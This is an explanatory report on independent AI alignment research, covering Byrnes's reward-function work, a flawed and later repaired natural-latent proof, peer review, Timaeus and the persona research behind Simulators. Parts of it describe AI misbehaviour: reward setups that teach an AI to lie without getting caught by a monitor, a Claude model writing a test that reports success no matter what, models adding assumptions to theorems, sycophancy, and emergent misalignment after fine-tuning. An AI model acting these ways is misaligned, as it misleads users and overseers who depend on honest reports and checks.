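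The other plan is to write something like human social instincts into the reward function. Some people grow up wise and kind, which suggests this could work in principle. Byrnes worries most that these instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where power is fairly balanced. He doubts anyone can give an AGI equivalent conditions. *Two paths forward* also argues that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough, because it would go on learning in the outside world, where Byrnes expects its innate rewards to matter far more than its upbringing.

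During 2025 he came to see the two plans as points on a spectrum, but said, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

### New work in 2025 and 2026

The progress Byrnes was proudest of in 2025 was on reward functions. He argued that "behaviourist" reward functions, his term for those that depend only on a system's outward behaviour, lead to scheming. Suppose a company penalises an AI whenever a monitor catches it lying. The AI isn't penalised for lies the monitor misses, so the penalty encourages it to lie without getting caught. Nora's reward, by contrast, depends on what she is thinking, so she feels bad about Tom's hand whether or not anyone is watching.

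Byrnes also separated two social rewards. Sympathy reward comes from thinking about how someone else feels. Approval reward comes from thinking that other people would approve of oneself, and Byrnes uses it to explain why people seek status and enforce norms. He thinks it also helps explain why many people find warnings about ruthless AI so alien, because people with a strong approval reward rarely want anything without caring what others would think of them for wanting it.

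In the 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes added reward function design to the research programmes he recommends and gave it a priority of four stars out of five. He complains that the field has put much more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. He also replies to people who hope that interpretability will solve the problem. Researchers might understand any single entry in a brain-like AGI's model of the world, but there would be millions of entries, and they would change as the system learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study them would fall behind a more careless competitor.

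None of this tells a programmer what code to write. Byrnes compared his year to wading through waist-deep mud, and he found alignment much harder than neuroscience, where experimental data already exist and every question has an answer. At the end of 2025 he still did not know what would happen if someone built an AGI with human-like social instincts. He planned to work on that question in 2026, with the longer-term aim of producing either pseudocode for a reward function or a proof that no solution exists.

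### If language models get there first

Language models may improve fast enough to make this agenda irrelevant. If companies reach superintelligence with descendants of today's models, few people will need to know how to align a system that learns like the brain.

Measurements from 2026 make this a serious objection. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

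Byrnes could answer that long tasks may still resemble work the models have seen, but that answer applies less easily to ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

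Byrnes prefers a far more demanding test. He asks whether an AI could found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without human intervention. In January 2026 he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

They are probably closer now, but people still have to step in often. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results.

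Byrnes guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. He admitted in December 2025 that they had not stopped yet, and added, "But any day now, right?" The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against this guess, because the benchmark requires learning unfamiliar games by experiment, which is much closer to what he thinks language models lack than answering exam questions is.

Byrnes also has a reply that doesn't depend on a plateau, which is that nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so researchers should prepare for several. Going by Arb Research's estimate of the agenda's size, less than 1 per cent of the people in technical AI safety work on it. Someone who gave Byrnes's scenario only a 10 per cent chance could reasonably want a larger share, provided they thought the problem was solvable.

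AI developers may also move towards Byrnes's scenario. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, have argued for AI that learns mainly from its own experience, and Byrnes replied in 2025 that their proposal had an unsolved alignment problem. *My research agenda and work*, which is about aligning future language models, predicts that developers will add continuous learning to them. It describes this as the most likely route to an AI that could take control, but allows that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first. The problem Byrnes describes applies more to language models as they learn more from reward instead of imitation.

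His forecast is hard to prove wrong because he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years but adds that it could come earlier or later than that. The results of 2026 make it less likely that his scenario comes first, but not so unlikely that it can be ignored.

Byrnes also disagrees with the people who are most pessimistic about current AI. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026) contrasts two camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think current progress leads directly to a scheming superintelligence, while almost everyone who studies language models is less sure. Byrnes gives what he calls his "true objection" to each camp.

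### From a hobby to a salary

Byrnes was a physicist before he worked on alignment. From 2015 he worked at Draper, a non-profit laboratory near Boston, on projects including atomic clocks, satellites and brain-computer interfaces. He chose alignment as his next hobby in March 2019 and hoped at first only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He wrote an introductory talk and gave it to one audience, then tried and failed to give it to another. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year in his spare time, while working full-time and raising children.

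The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application and told him what it lacked, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile, people passed the application around, which led to the grant offer a few months later.

In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes credits the grant to Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the money goes. Like a regrantor, the winner can decide alone to fund an unorthodox agenda. Barnes later founded METR, whose measurements now make Byrnes's premise harder to defend.

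The grant covered 18 months, from March 2021 to August 2022. Byrnes published his series between January and May 2022, starting about ten months after the grant began. On a six-month grant, he would have had to apply for renewal before publishing any of the series, with only shorter posts to show.

The Astera Institute, a foundation created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has supported Byrnes since August 2022. He is a research fellow at Astera, according to Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*. The position does not seem to have changed what he works on, since Astera's page about him, *Steve Byrnes*, describes his research in almost the same words as his own website.

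Byrnes mainly gained time. His account of social instincts, which he described as years in the making, appeared in November 2024, more than two years after he joined. He then spent 2025 on a harder problem without solving it, which would have been risky on short grants. He also has a coworker, Seth Herd. Byrnes rethought and rewrote a draft on social drives because Herd caught a mistake in it.

Byrnes still appears to be the only person sustaining the agenda, though others find his model useful. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account "a remarkable synthesis", and its author had proposed as early as 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals for training the cortex. Some of the neuroscience might therefore continue without Byrnes. But when he turned to alignment in 2025, he put most of his own neuroscience on hold and published part of his to-do list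 in case readers wanted to take it up, which suggests that he had nobody to hand it to. A successor could start with the series, which he has kept revising and which is also available as a 225-page document, but would need to find funding.

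## How work is checked when the researcher has no colleagues

Seth Herd could catch the mistake in Byrnes's draft because the two work together. Most independent researchers have nobody whose job includes reading their drafts. Many also do theory, where a wrong step can go unnoticed for a long time because no experiment depends on it.

### Substitutes for a supervisor, a department and a referee

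An employed researcher usually has a supervisor who asks whether a project is worth doing and colleagues who argue with her about drafts of the paper. Referees read the paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and other groups may later try to repeat the result.

An independent researcher's funder does part of a supervisor's job by reviewing the work once or twice a year and deciding whether to keep paying for it. A rejection may come with useful advice, as Byrnes's did. But a fund manager with hundreds of applications rarely has time to check a proof line by line, so renewal mostly depends on whether the work looks promising.

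Colleagues are harder to replace, though residencies and shared offices help researchers who can move. CEEALAR in Blackpool has offered researchers cheap or free lodging, and the London Initiative for Safe AI has given them desks near people from small organisations. When a reader asked Wentworth about the benefits of joining an institute for independent researchers, he replied that none existed. He then remembered the Ronin Institute, which offers an affiliation and a social circle to independent researchers in almost any academic field, though he knew little about it.

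Peer review has been patchy. Kosoy's theorems fit an established conference, but much alignment theory does not. *An Alignment Journal*, a post by the founders of a new journal, says that workshops filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the paper they later called mediocre for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

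The new journal opened for submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. It pays and credits its reviewers, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. According to its website, reviewers earn a bonus for finishing early, and authors can submit a preprint at any time in any format, which should suit people who now write forum posts. Kosoy is on the senior editorial board. Paying reviewers gives them a reason to find the time, but it cannot increase the number of people who understand infra-Bayesianism, many of whom have worked with Kosoy.

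Replication in mathematics means working through a proof again, preferably by a different method. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem about Alice and Bob using information theory, where Wentworth and Lorell had used diagrams. Its author did this to understand the result. A second proof by a different method is strong evidence that a theorem is right, but an independent researcher gets one only if someone happens to want to work it out.

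### Why forum comments are sparse for unusual work

Most independent researchers look for criticism on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An experienced researcher who finds a post unpromising usually closes it without commenting. Explaining what is wrong with an unfamiliar framework can take hours, and the person explaining gets little in return. Without comments, the author can't tell whether readers thought the idea was wrong, found it obvious or gave up halfway through.

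In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 guide for newcomers, the independent researcher Koen Holtman said it was about equally valid to call the forums a big tent for every new idea or a hangout for researchers with particular tastes. He warned that good new ideas may draw little interest there, and advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the response.

*An Alignment Journal* similarly calls the feedback on preprints and forum posts "extremely uneven and illegible", and says that all but the most popular work often gets no deep review from experts. People founding a journal have a reason to stress this, but even Wentworth, one of the best-known independents, has had an important result go almost unexamined.

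### A proof that stood for eight weeks

In spring 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that any system with an approximate stochastic natural latent also has a deterministic one with comparable error. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof, and they expected to build nearly all their later work on it.

The proof relied on a result about resampling. Suppose a latent L meets the looser redundancy condition, so that an observer who has seen either X₁ or X₂ learns almost nothing more about L from the other. L is then replaced with a new latent, sampled from the distribution of L given X₂. Given X₂, X₁ provides no further information about the new latent, so half of the condition holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) claimed that the error in the other half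 is at most nine times the original error.

They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse predictions are when they use one probability distribution and another is true. The divergence is awkward to work with because it does not behave like a distance, but they argued that for very small errors it is proportional to the square of an ordinary distance. To make the errors that small, they blended the latent with a constant so that it carried information only rarely, which shrank every error by the same factor. Three steps, each no longer than √ε, lead from the original distribution to the resampled one, so the total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

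Jeremy Gillen commented that the shrinking step felt "like magic" and made him "kinda suspicious", though everything else made sense to him. About a month later, the post had only two comments, his and Wentworth's reply. The post announcing the larger theorem was more popular, eventually reaching 127 points. One reader called it evidence that the agenda could make deep progress at all.

Gillen and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proof in a project at Dovetail, the agent foundations group. They had meant to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before the work started. Gillen and Harwood recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they needed about 20 hours to find a fatal flaw and several more days to understand and verify it. They reported the flaw in mid-October, about eight weeks after the proof appeared.

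The flaw lay in the approximation, which is accurate only when the ratio between the two probabilities is close to 1. The shrinking step makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio unchanged. If a rare outcome is 100 times more likely under the true distribution than under the one used to predict it, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however rare the outcome is. If the outcome is a million times more likely, the factor is about 6.4, and it keeps growing with the ratio.

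Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they found others in which it could grow without limit.

The discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* records that Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches and taken them for rounding errors. One of the people who found the counterexample also suspected an error at first, and spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. He and his partner switched to software that could calculate to any precision, found a bug in that software, and switched again.

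Having a colleague was not enough for Wentworth and Lorell, even though they had the evidence. They also needed readers who could spend several days on an anomaly, and they were lucky to find them. ARIA, the British state funder that also supports Kosoy, paid for Harwood's share of the work.

They investigated the problem in public, posting updates under the comment that reported it. By the third, they were more than 80 per cent sure that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

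On 31 October, about two weeks after the report, Lorell published a version of the resampling result that works. It measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. No probability can be more than twice that average, so extreme ratios affect the error much less. With this measure, none of the new latent's errors exceeds five times the sum of the old ones. But Lorell was not sure that he and Wentworth should switch measures, and the larger theorem still had no proof under the old one.

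Gillen and Harwood tried for months to prove the conjecture, without success. They had good evidence for it, because tens of hours of automated searching found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They hoped to show that the error of any stochastic latent is at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of three quantities: the information X and Y share, the uncertainty left in X given Y, and the uncertainty left in Y given X.

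A commenter ruled out this approach as a general proof with a short counterexample. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are independent on the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities equal k bits. A good colleague would have done the same check, and a stranger could do it quickly because Gillen and Harwood had stated exactly what they hoped to prove.

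Lorell's computer-checked proof appeared about a year after the original post, according to the notice now at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and so roughly ten months after the flaw was found. It proves the theorem, but allows the deterministic latent's total error to be up to 1,771 times the stochastic one's.

A bound that loose has little practical use. Harwood pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial deterministic latents always exist, a constant and a copy of one of the variables. If X and Y each have two possible values, one of these latents always has a total error of half a bit or less. The new theorem therefore improves on them only when the stochastic error is below about 0.0003 bits. Readers have since reduced the constant to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.005 bits. Another reader reports that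 the true constant is at least 1.948, so the searches that gave 1.82 had missed the worst cases.

### Telling an unusual agenda from a mistaken one

A field that invites outsiders to bring new frames will also attract cranks and capable people who spend years on an error. Wentworth says that judging research quality is hard and that everybody disagrees about it. He recommends two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? The most common mistake he sees in newcomers is having no answer to these questions.

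He also distinguishes plans meant to solve the problem from plans meant to look as if they do. When a reader proposed spending eight weeks on alignment to find out whether he was suited to it, Wentworth thought that was too short and suggested 12 to 16. He added that a funder would care more about a description of how the reader had worked than about his results. Holtman suggested a quicker test, skimming a range of agendas to see which looked promising. If they all looked the same, the reader probably lacked the judgement needed to work alone.

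These tests catch people who haven't thought about the problem, but a confident crank will have answers to both of Hamming's questions. How a researcher responds to criticism is more informative. A crank typically treats each objection as a sign that the critic has not understood. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, stated their claim precisely enough for strangers to refute it and offered money to anyone who could prove it. When it failed, they thanked the people who had found the flaw and added a notice to the top of the original post.

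It also helps if outsiders can use some of the results without accepting the agenda's premise, as they can with Kosoy's bandit theorems and some of Byrnes's neuroscience.

Readers of theory without experiments can check whether the reasoning is correct, but they have much more trouble judging whether it is about the right things, because no proof can settle that question. Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem on deterministic latents to support almost everything they did next. A year later, a reader who had put a lot of computing into improving Lorell's bound wrote that he didn't think it was particularly important to the agenda compared with lots of other work.

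Experimenters learn that something is wrong when an effect they predicted does not appear. But a theory about AI systems that nobody has built can be consistent and still irrelevant, and the theorist may not find out for decades. Until then, readers can check whether the theory explains anything it was not designed to explain, and whether the theorist has ever abandoned an idea. Byrnes, for example, says his first original ideas were bad. A theorist could still pass both tests while working on the wrong problem.

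### Language models as critics

A researcher without colleagues can now ask a language model for criticism, but the feedback may well be flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model's responses too sycophantic. Flattery is particularly dangerous for someone working alone on an unusual idea, since she may have no other reader to correct a false impression of its merit.

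LessWrong began to receive many submissions written partly or wholly by language models, some from people whom a chatbot had convinced they had made a breakthrough. In March 2025, its moderators published a policy asking authors who used AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words (40 minutes for a 2,000-word post), leave out anything they could not verify or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The policy protects readers' time, but a moderator who judges partly by style will sometimes reject a sound idea.

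One comment on Lorell's October proof shows how a model can make a check sound stronger than it is. The commenter, who had not tried to understand the theorem in depth, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test it. The model wrote a program that tried four distributions and then printed that all the examples verified the theorem. The program would have printed that line even if every check had failed.

The commenter admitted to not having read the code. A further search for a counterexample, using optimisation, also found none. This is weak evidence, since the false theorem of August would probably have passed similar tests because its worst counterexamples involved probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹.

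Models also find real errors. After Lorell's 2026 proof, a reader proposed a version of the theorem that he considered better. He conjectured that even if the deterministic latent were required to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, its redundancy error could not be much larger. Another reader gave the conjecture to Claude Opus 5, which found a counterexample.

In the counterexample, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is sometimes wrong. Let h be the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A stochastic latent that reveals X with probability λ, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a redundancy error of λh and explains a share λ of the connection between X and Y. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X only some of the time. If it is constant, it explains none of the connection and fails the requirement. Otherwise, its redundancy error is at least h. When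 λ is 0.001, that is at least 1,000 times the stochastic latent's error, and a smaller λ makes the ratio larger. The reader who had proposed the conjecture agreed that it was false.

Lorell used language models for about a month to produce the 2026 proof. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. One reader had written his own formal version without AI before the proof came out, and he was able to connect Lorell's proof to it. He said he had seen AI systems add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove.

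A person can make the same kind of mistake. Another reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations. Every step of the proof was valid, but after announcing the result he realised that it covered latents an observer can recover from all but one of the observations. He had wanted latents an observer can recover from any single observation, and he later added that case.

Outside Lean, it can be very hard to tell how much of a model's work is valid. One person spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable to prove the same conjecture and got a purported proof. He asked it to write the proof in Lean and gave up after another week. The model had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and he could not tell whether anything sound was left.

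Language models are therefore most useful as critics when there is another way to check their criticism. This is possible for a good part of Wentworth, Lorell and Kosoy's work, but for much less of Byrnes's, because a proof checker can't establish whether the hypothalamus contains a compassion circuit. Even in mathematics, a verified proof may teach its readers little. Lorell declined to write out his proof in prose because it was unfit for "even impolite human company", and hoped that a simpler one would explain why the theorem holds.

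### Isolation and the argument for joining a team

There seems to be no survey or interview study of isolation among independent alignment researchers, so it is unclear how common isolation is or how much it harms the work. Individual accounts differ, and they leave out people who left quietly. rmoehn found the work discouraging and lived far from anyone who did it, while Byrnes agreed with Wentworth that it is an awesome job. One reader of Wentworth's guide, an academic new to the field, felt "just a little lonely and a little lost" and asked others to get in touch.

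Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that independent research suits only a small subset of people, and only for a time. He had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and acknowledged that this made him biased. He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would accept the risk. He had the impression that women were more reluctant than men, though he called his evidence anecdotal. He also thought that most people work better and have more fun in a team, and that grants for individuals were hard to get.

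His main concern was wasted talent. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places, based on Apollo's hiring round and the people other organisations and training programmes had rejected. He wanted many more organisations and suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a first year. He thought little would be lost if more than half of these organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have had no way to contribute.

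He expected critics to say that the field lacked good agendas and experienced mentors more than it lacked organisations. He answered that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work while it developed its own ideas. This is sensible advice for a group doing interpretability, where there is plenty to extend, but someone who thinks the mainstream is studying the wrong systems would have to spend that year on work she considers mistaken.

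Byrnes, who had a family and a career, avoided much of the risk by keeping his job until he had a grant, but he warned that this works only if the job leaves some time and energy free. Other readers of Wentworth's guide wanted to work independently to escape academia's pressure to publish and constant grant applications, and one called a larger community of independent researchers one of the most robust ways to turn money into insight. None of them had evidence that independent researchers produce more than they would in a team.

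Hobbhahn objected to working alone much more than to unusual ideas or very small groups. He recommended that founders start in groups of two to five, with independent funding for half a year, to see whether they worked well together and could find a good agenda. He also named two young theoretical agendas, each grown out of one person's work, and said he would give either of them $500,000 or more for a year if he had the money.

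## How agendas move between individuals, institutes and laboratories

Hobbhahn argued that more researchers should turn their agendas into organisations. Shortly afterwards, three people founded Timaeus to apply a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. It is no longer a very small group. Agendas also move or end in other ways. AI companies have taken up ideas from forum posts, an institute has let its theorists go, and at least one agenda has become inactive with nobody to continue it.

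### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, began developing singular learning theory in the late 1990s to study statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, because their parameters can change in many directions without changing what the network does. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, taught the theory to students there, including Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to it for LessWrong. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) then set out plans for a remote organisation that would do research and train researchers. By then, universities had paid for most of the theory's development over about 25 years.

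The founders wanted to know which solution a network learns when several fit its training data. Two networks can give the same answers in training and behave very differently afterwards. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which people used before they had the science to prevent disasters. He wants a theory that relates training data to the structures inside a network, so developers can predict how the network will generalise.

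The central formula applies to a Bayesian learner, which gives more weight to parameter settings that fit the data better. For all the settings around one solution,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the solution's loss, meaning its average prediction error per example.
- λ is the learning coefficient, which is smaller for simpler solutions.
- F is the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total weight the learner gives to those settings. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest F.

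The second term comes from counting settings that are nearly as good as the best one. If a setting's loss is ε above the best, the learner multiplies its weight by e^(−nε), so only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best matter much. Their volume is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n.

With a single parameter w, λ depends on how steeply the loss rises from its minimum. If the loss rises as w², the values of w with loss within ε of the minimum span a width of 2√ε, and λ is ½. If it rises as w⁴, they span 2ε^¼, and λ is ¼. The flatter curve has the smaller λ because this width shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. In a conventional statistical model, each parameter adds ½ to λ. A network can have a far lower λ than its number of parameters would suggest if many changes to those parameters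 have no effect.

Suppose solution A is simpler than solution B but less accurate, with a loss 0.01 higher and a λ that is 5 lower. The difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 5 log n

With 1,000 examples this is 10 − 34.5, or −24.5, and the learner prefers A by about 45 billion to one. With 10,000 examples it is 100 − 46, or 54, and the learner overwhelmingly prefers B. The preference switches near 4,200 examples, where the two terms cancel. A network that behaved like this learner could therefore switch methods partway through training with little advance sign in its loss.

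If both solutions fit the data equally well, the first term cancels and the simpler solution is favored, however much data there is. That would be a problem if the developers wanted the other solution. More data of the same kind would not help them, but examples on which the two solutions disagree would.

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian updating, so it was unclear whether any of this applied to them. In its first progress report, Timaeus gave as one of its main uncertainties whether researchers could estimate quantities like λ at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. Edmund Lau and colleagues had proposed a way to estimate λ in 2023. They start from a trained network, sample many slightly different parameter settings around it, and measure how much worse those settings do on average:

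estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. A network in a flatter valley would have a smaller rise and therefore a lower estimate.

By 2025 researchers had good evidence that the estimates measure something real. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), by Hoogland and colleagues, used them to divide the training of a small language model into stages. These matched changes in what the model could do, such as moving from common word pairs to longer phrases and then to continuing patterns from earlier in the text. Einar Urdshals and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that models with a lower λ were easier to compress, as one would expect if λ measures complexity.

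Timaeus and its collaborators then worked on tracing behaviour back to data. Philipp Alexander Kreer and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training example influences a given output by checking whether the losses on the two rise and fall together across slightly altered copies of the network. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Murfet tried the reverse, choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure. They trained small networks to recognise balanced brackets, a task on which different algorithms can get every training example right. One might only count opening and closing brackets, while another checks that they nest properly. By reweighting the examples according to each solution's λ, Wang and Murfet could select which algorithm a network learned.

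This directly tests the idea behind the formula and is close to what alignment researchers would like to do. But a bracket task has a few known solutions, and nobody has a list of the solutions available to a frontier model. Timaeus has advertised for staff to work on more immediate uses, including detecting backdoors and measuring how easily someone could reverse a model's safety training. If these uses succeed, the theory will have practical value even if nobody can use it to choose a large model's motives.

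In the Shallow Review's table, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people did this kind of work in 2025, not all of them at Timaeus, and counted 14 papers in a year. The table lists Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, as funders. Larger funding followed, and Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants in January 2025 worth $1,557,000 in total, about as much as 36 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

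By January 2026, Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, and Murfet was its director of research. It was hiring researchers as contractors at $50 to $100 an hour, which included a premium of about 30 per cent in place of health insurance and paid leave. Some of its staff had colleagues but little more job security than freelancers.

The founders kept the mathematics and gained enough people to test it, but the agenda became more orthodox in the process. By the upper estimate, dozens of researchers now work on it, and they accept that today's networks are the right thing to study. Unlike most interpretability work, the agenda still starts from theory, but it no longer clearly meets either criterion for being unorthodox.

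### Simulators and the study of AI personas

The "Simulators" account of language models reached the AI companies without going through an institute. The pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. Janus was then working at Conjecture, a London AI start-up, so the essay was not strictly independent work. Conjecture is still active, but Arb Research knew of no public technical safety output from it in the year to November 2025.

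Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is something like a simulator, not the agent with goals, question-answering oracle, or tool that alignment researchers had usually imagined advanced AI to be. The simulator can continue any document, and so can produce any character who might appear in one. Janus called these characters simulacra. The simulator differs from them much as the laws of physics differ from the things that obey them. A model that writes a quarrel between a doctor and a fraudster produces the words of both, and it makes little sense to ask which of them has the model's goals.

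*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and two co-authors, adopted this vocabulary and credited janus. It used the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person who says she has thought of an object has usually chosen one. When a language model reveals its object at the end of the game, the user can regenerate that reply and may get a different object that also fits all the previous answers. This suggests that the model had never chosen an object and that several continuations had remained possible.

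The essay applies less to chatbots than to models trained only on prediction, because companies train chatbots further to play one helpful assistant. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic addressed chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They present this as a development of existing ideas, including those in *Simulators*. They leave open whether the assistant character accounts for all of a chatbot's behaviour or whether some agency might lie outside it.

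The experiments behind this work don't depend on janus's argument. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of unrelated questions. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. This suggests that, besides learning to write bad code, the model had learned something about the kind of character who would slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

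Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for such a character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found an internal feature that was active on text from morally dubious characters and became more active after the bad training. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's behaviour.

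At Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for traits such as sycophancy by comparing a model's internal activity under instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. They used two open models, so outsiders could repeat the work.

These results support the claim that models represent characters and that training can move a model from one to another. They do not show that a model contains only a neutral simulator and its characters, which is the stronger reading of janus's essay. Researchers who search for persona features are also likely to describe what they find in terms of personas.

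The influence of janus's essay is hard to separate from the appeal of its idea. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (December 2022) that models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text. Researchers at the companies would probably have arrived at something similar without janus, perhaps a little later and in different words. Janus did give them a memorable vocabulary that they could pick up just by reading the essay.

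They left behind much of janus's interest in models before assistant training and in the strange range of things such models can produce, though janus still pursues some of it. The Shallow Review lists janus alongside OpenAI and Anthropic under research on character training, and also under "model psychopathology", the study of odd behaviour in language models, which it estimates at 5 to 20 full-time equivalents.

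### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employed several of the best-known agent-foundations researchers, so its decision to stop this work had a large effect on a small field. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of its agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and backed the team, turned to other priorities because, as AI advanced faster, they lost hope that this kind of theory would produce important results in time.

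In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. Even at an assumed cost of $200,000 each, four theorists would have taken about a seventh of that year's budget, so money was not the immediate problem. But the institute now thought catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research, and it was hiring people to make that case to politicians and the public.

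The managers had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. One reader of the newsletter asked why they had rejected this, arguing that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment. Someone at MIRI replied that its leaders were glad the research existed but didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

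Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He came to think that the researchers would do better in an organisation of their own, where they could raise money and choose their agendas, than in one with little hope for their work. He was trying to arrange a fiscal sponsor for them, but the group had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. A second commenter thought they shouldn't try to agree on an agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation for people with separate projects. This was reasonable as a way to approach the research, but funders find it easier to support an organisation with a leader than four people with different plans.

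The researchers went separate ways, and Abram Demski continued his work on tiling agents without a salary. His August post, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), says that the decision to leave, and later his search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a Patreon page to collect regular donations. One commenter noted that to earn a salary he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer, apparently $50 a month. Two hundred such supporters would have brought in $120,000 a year before fees. Demski later raised research money through Manifund.

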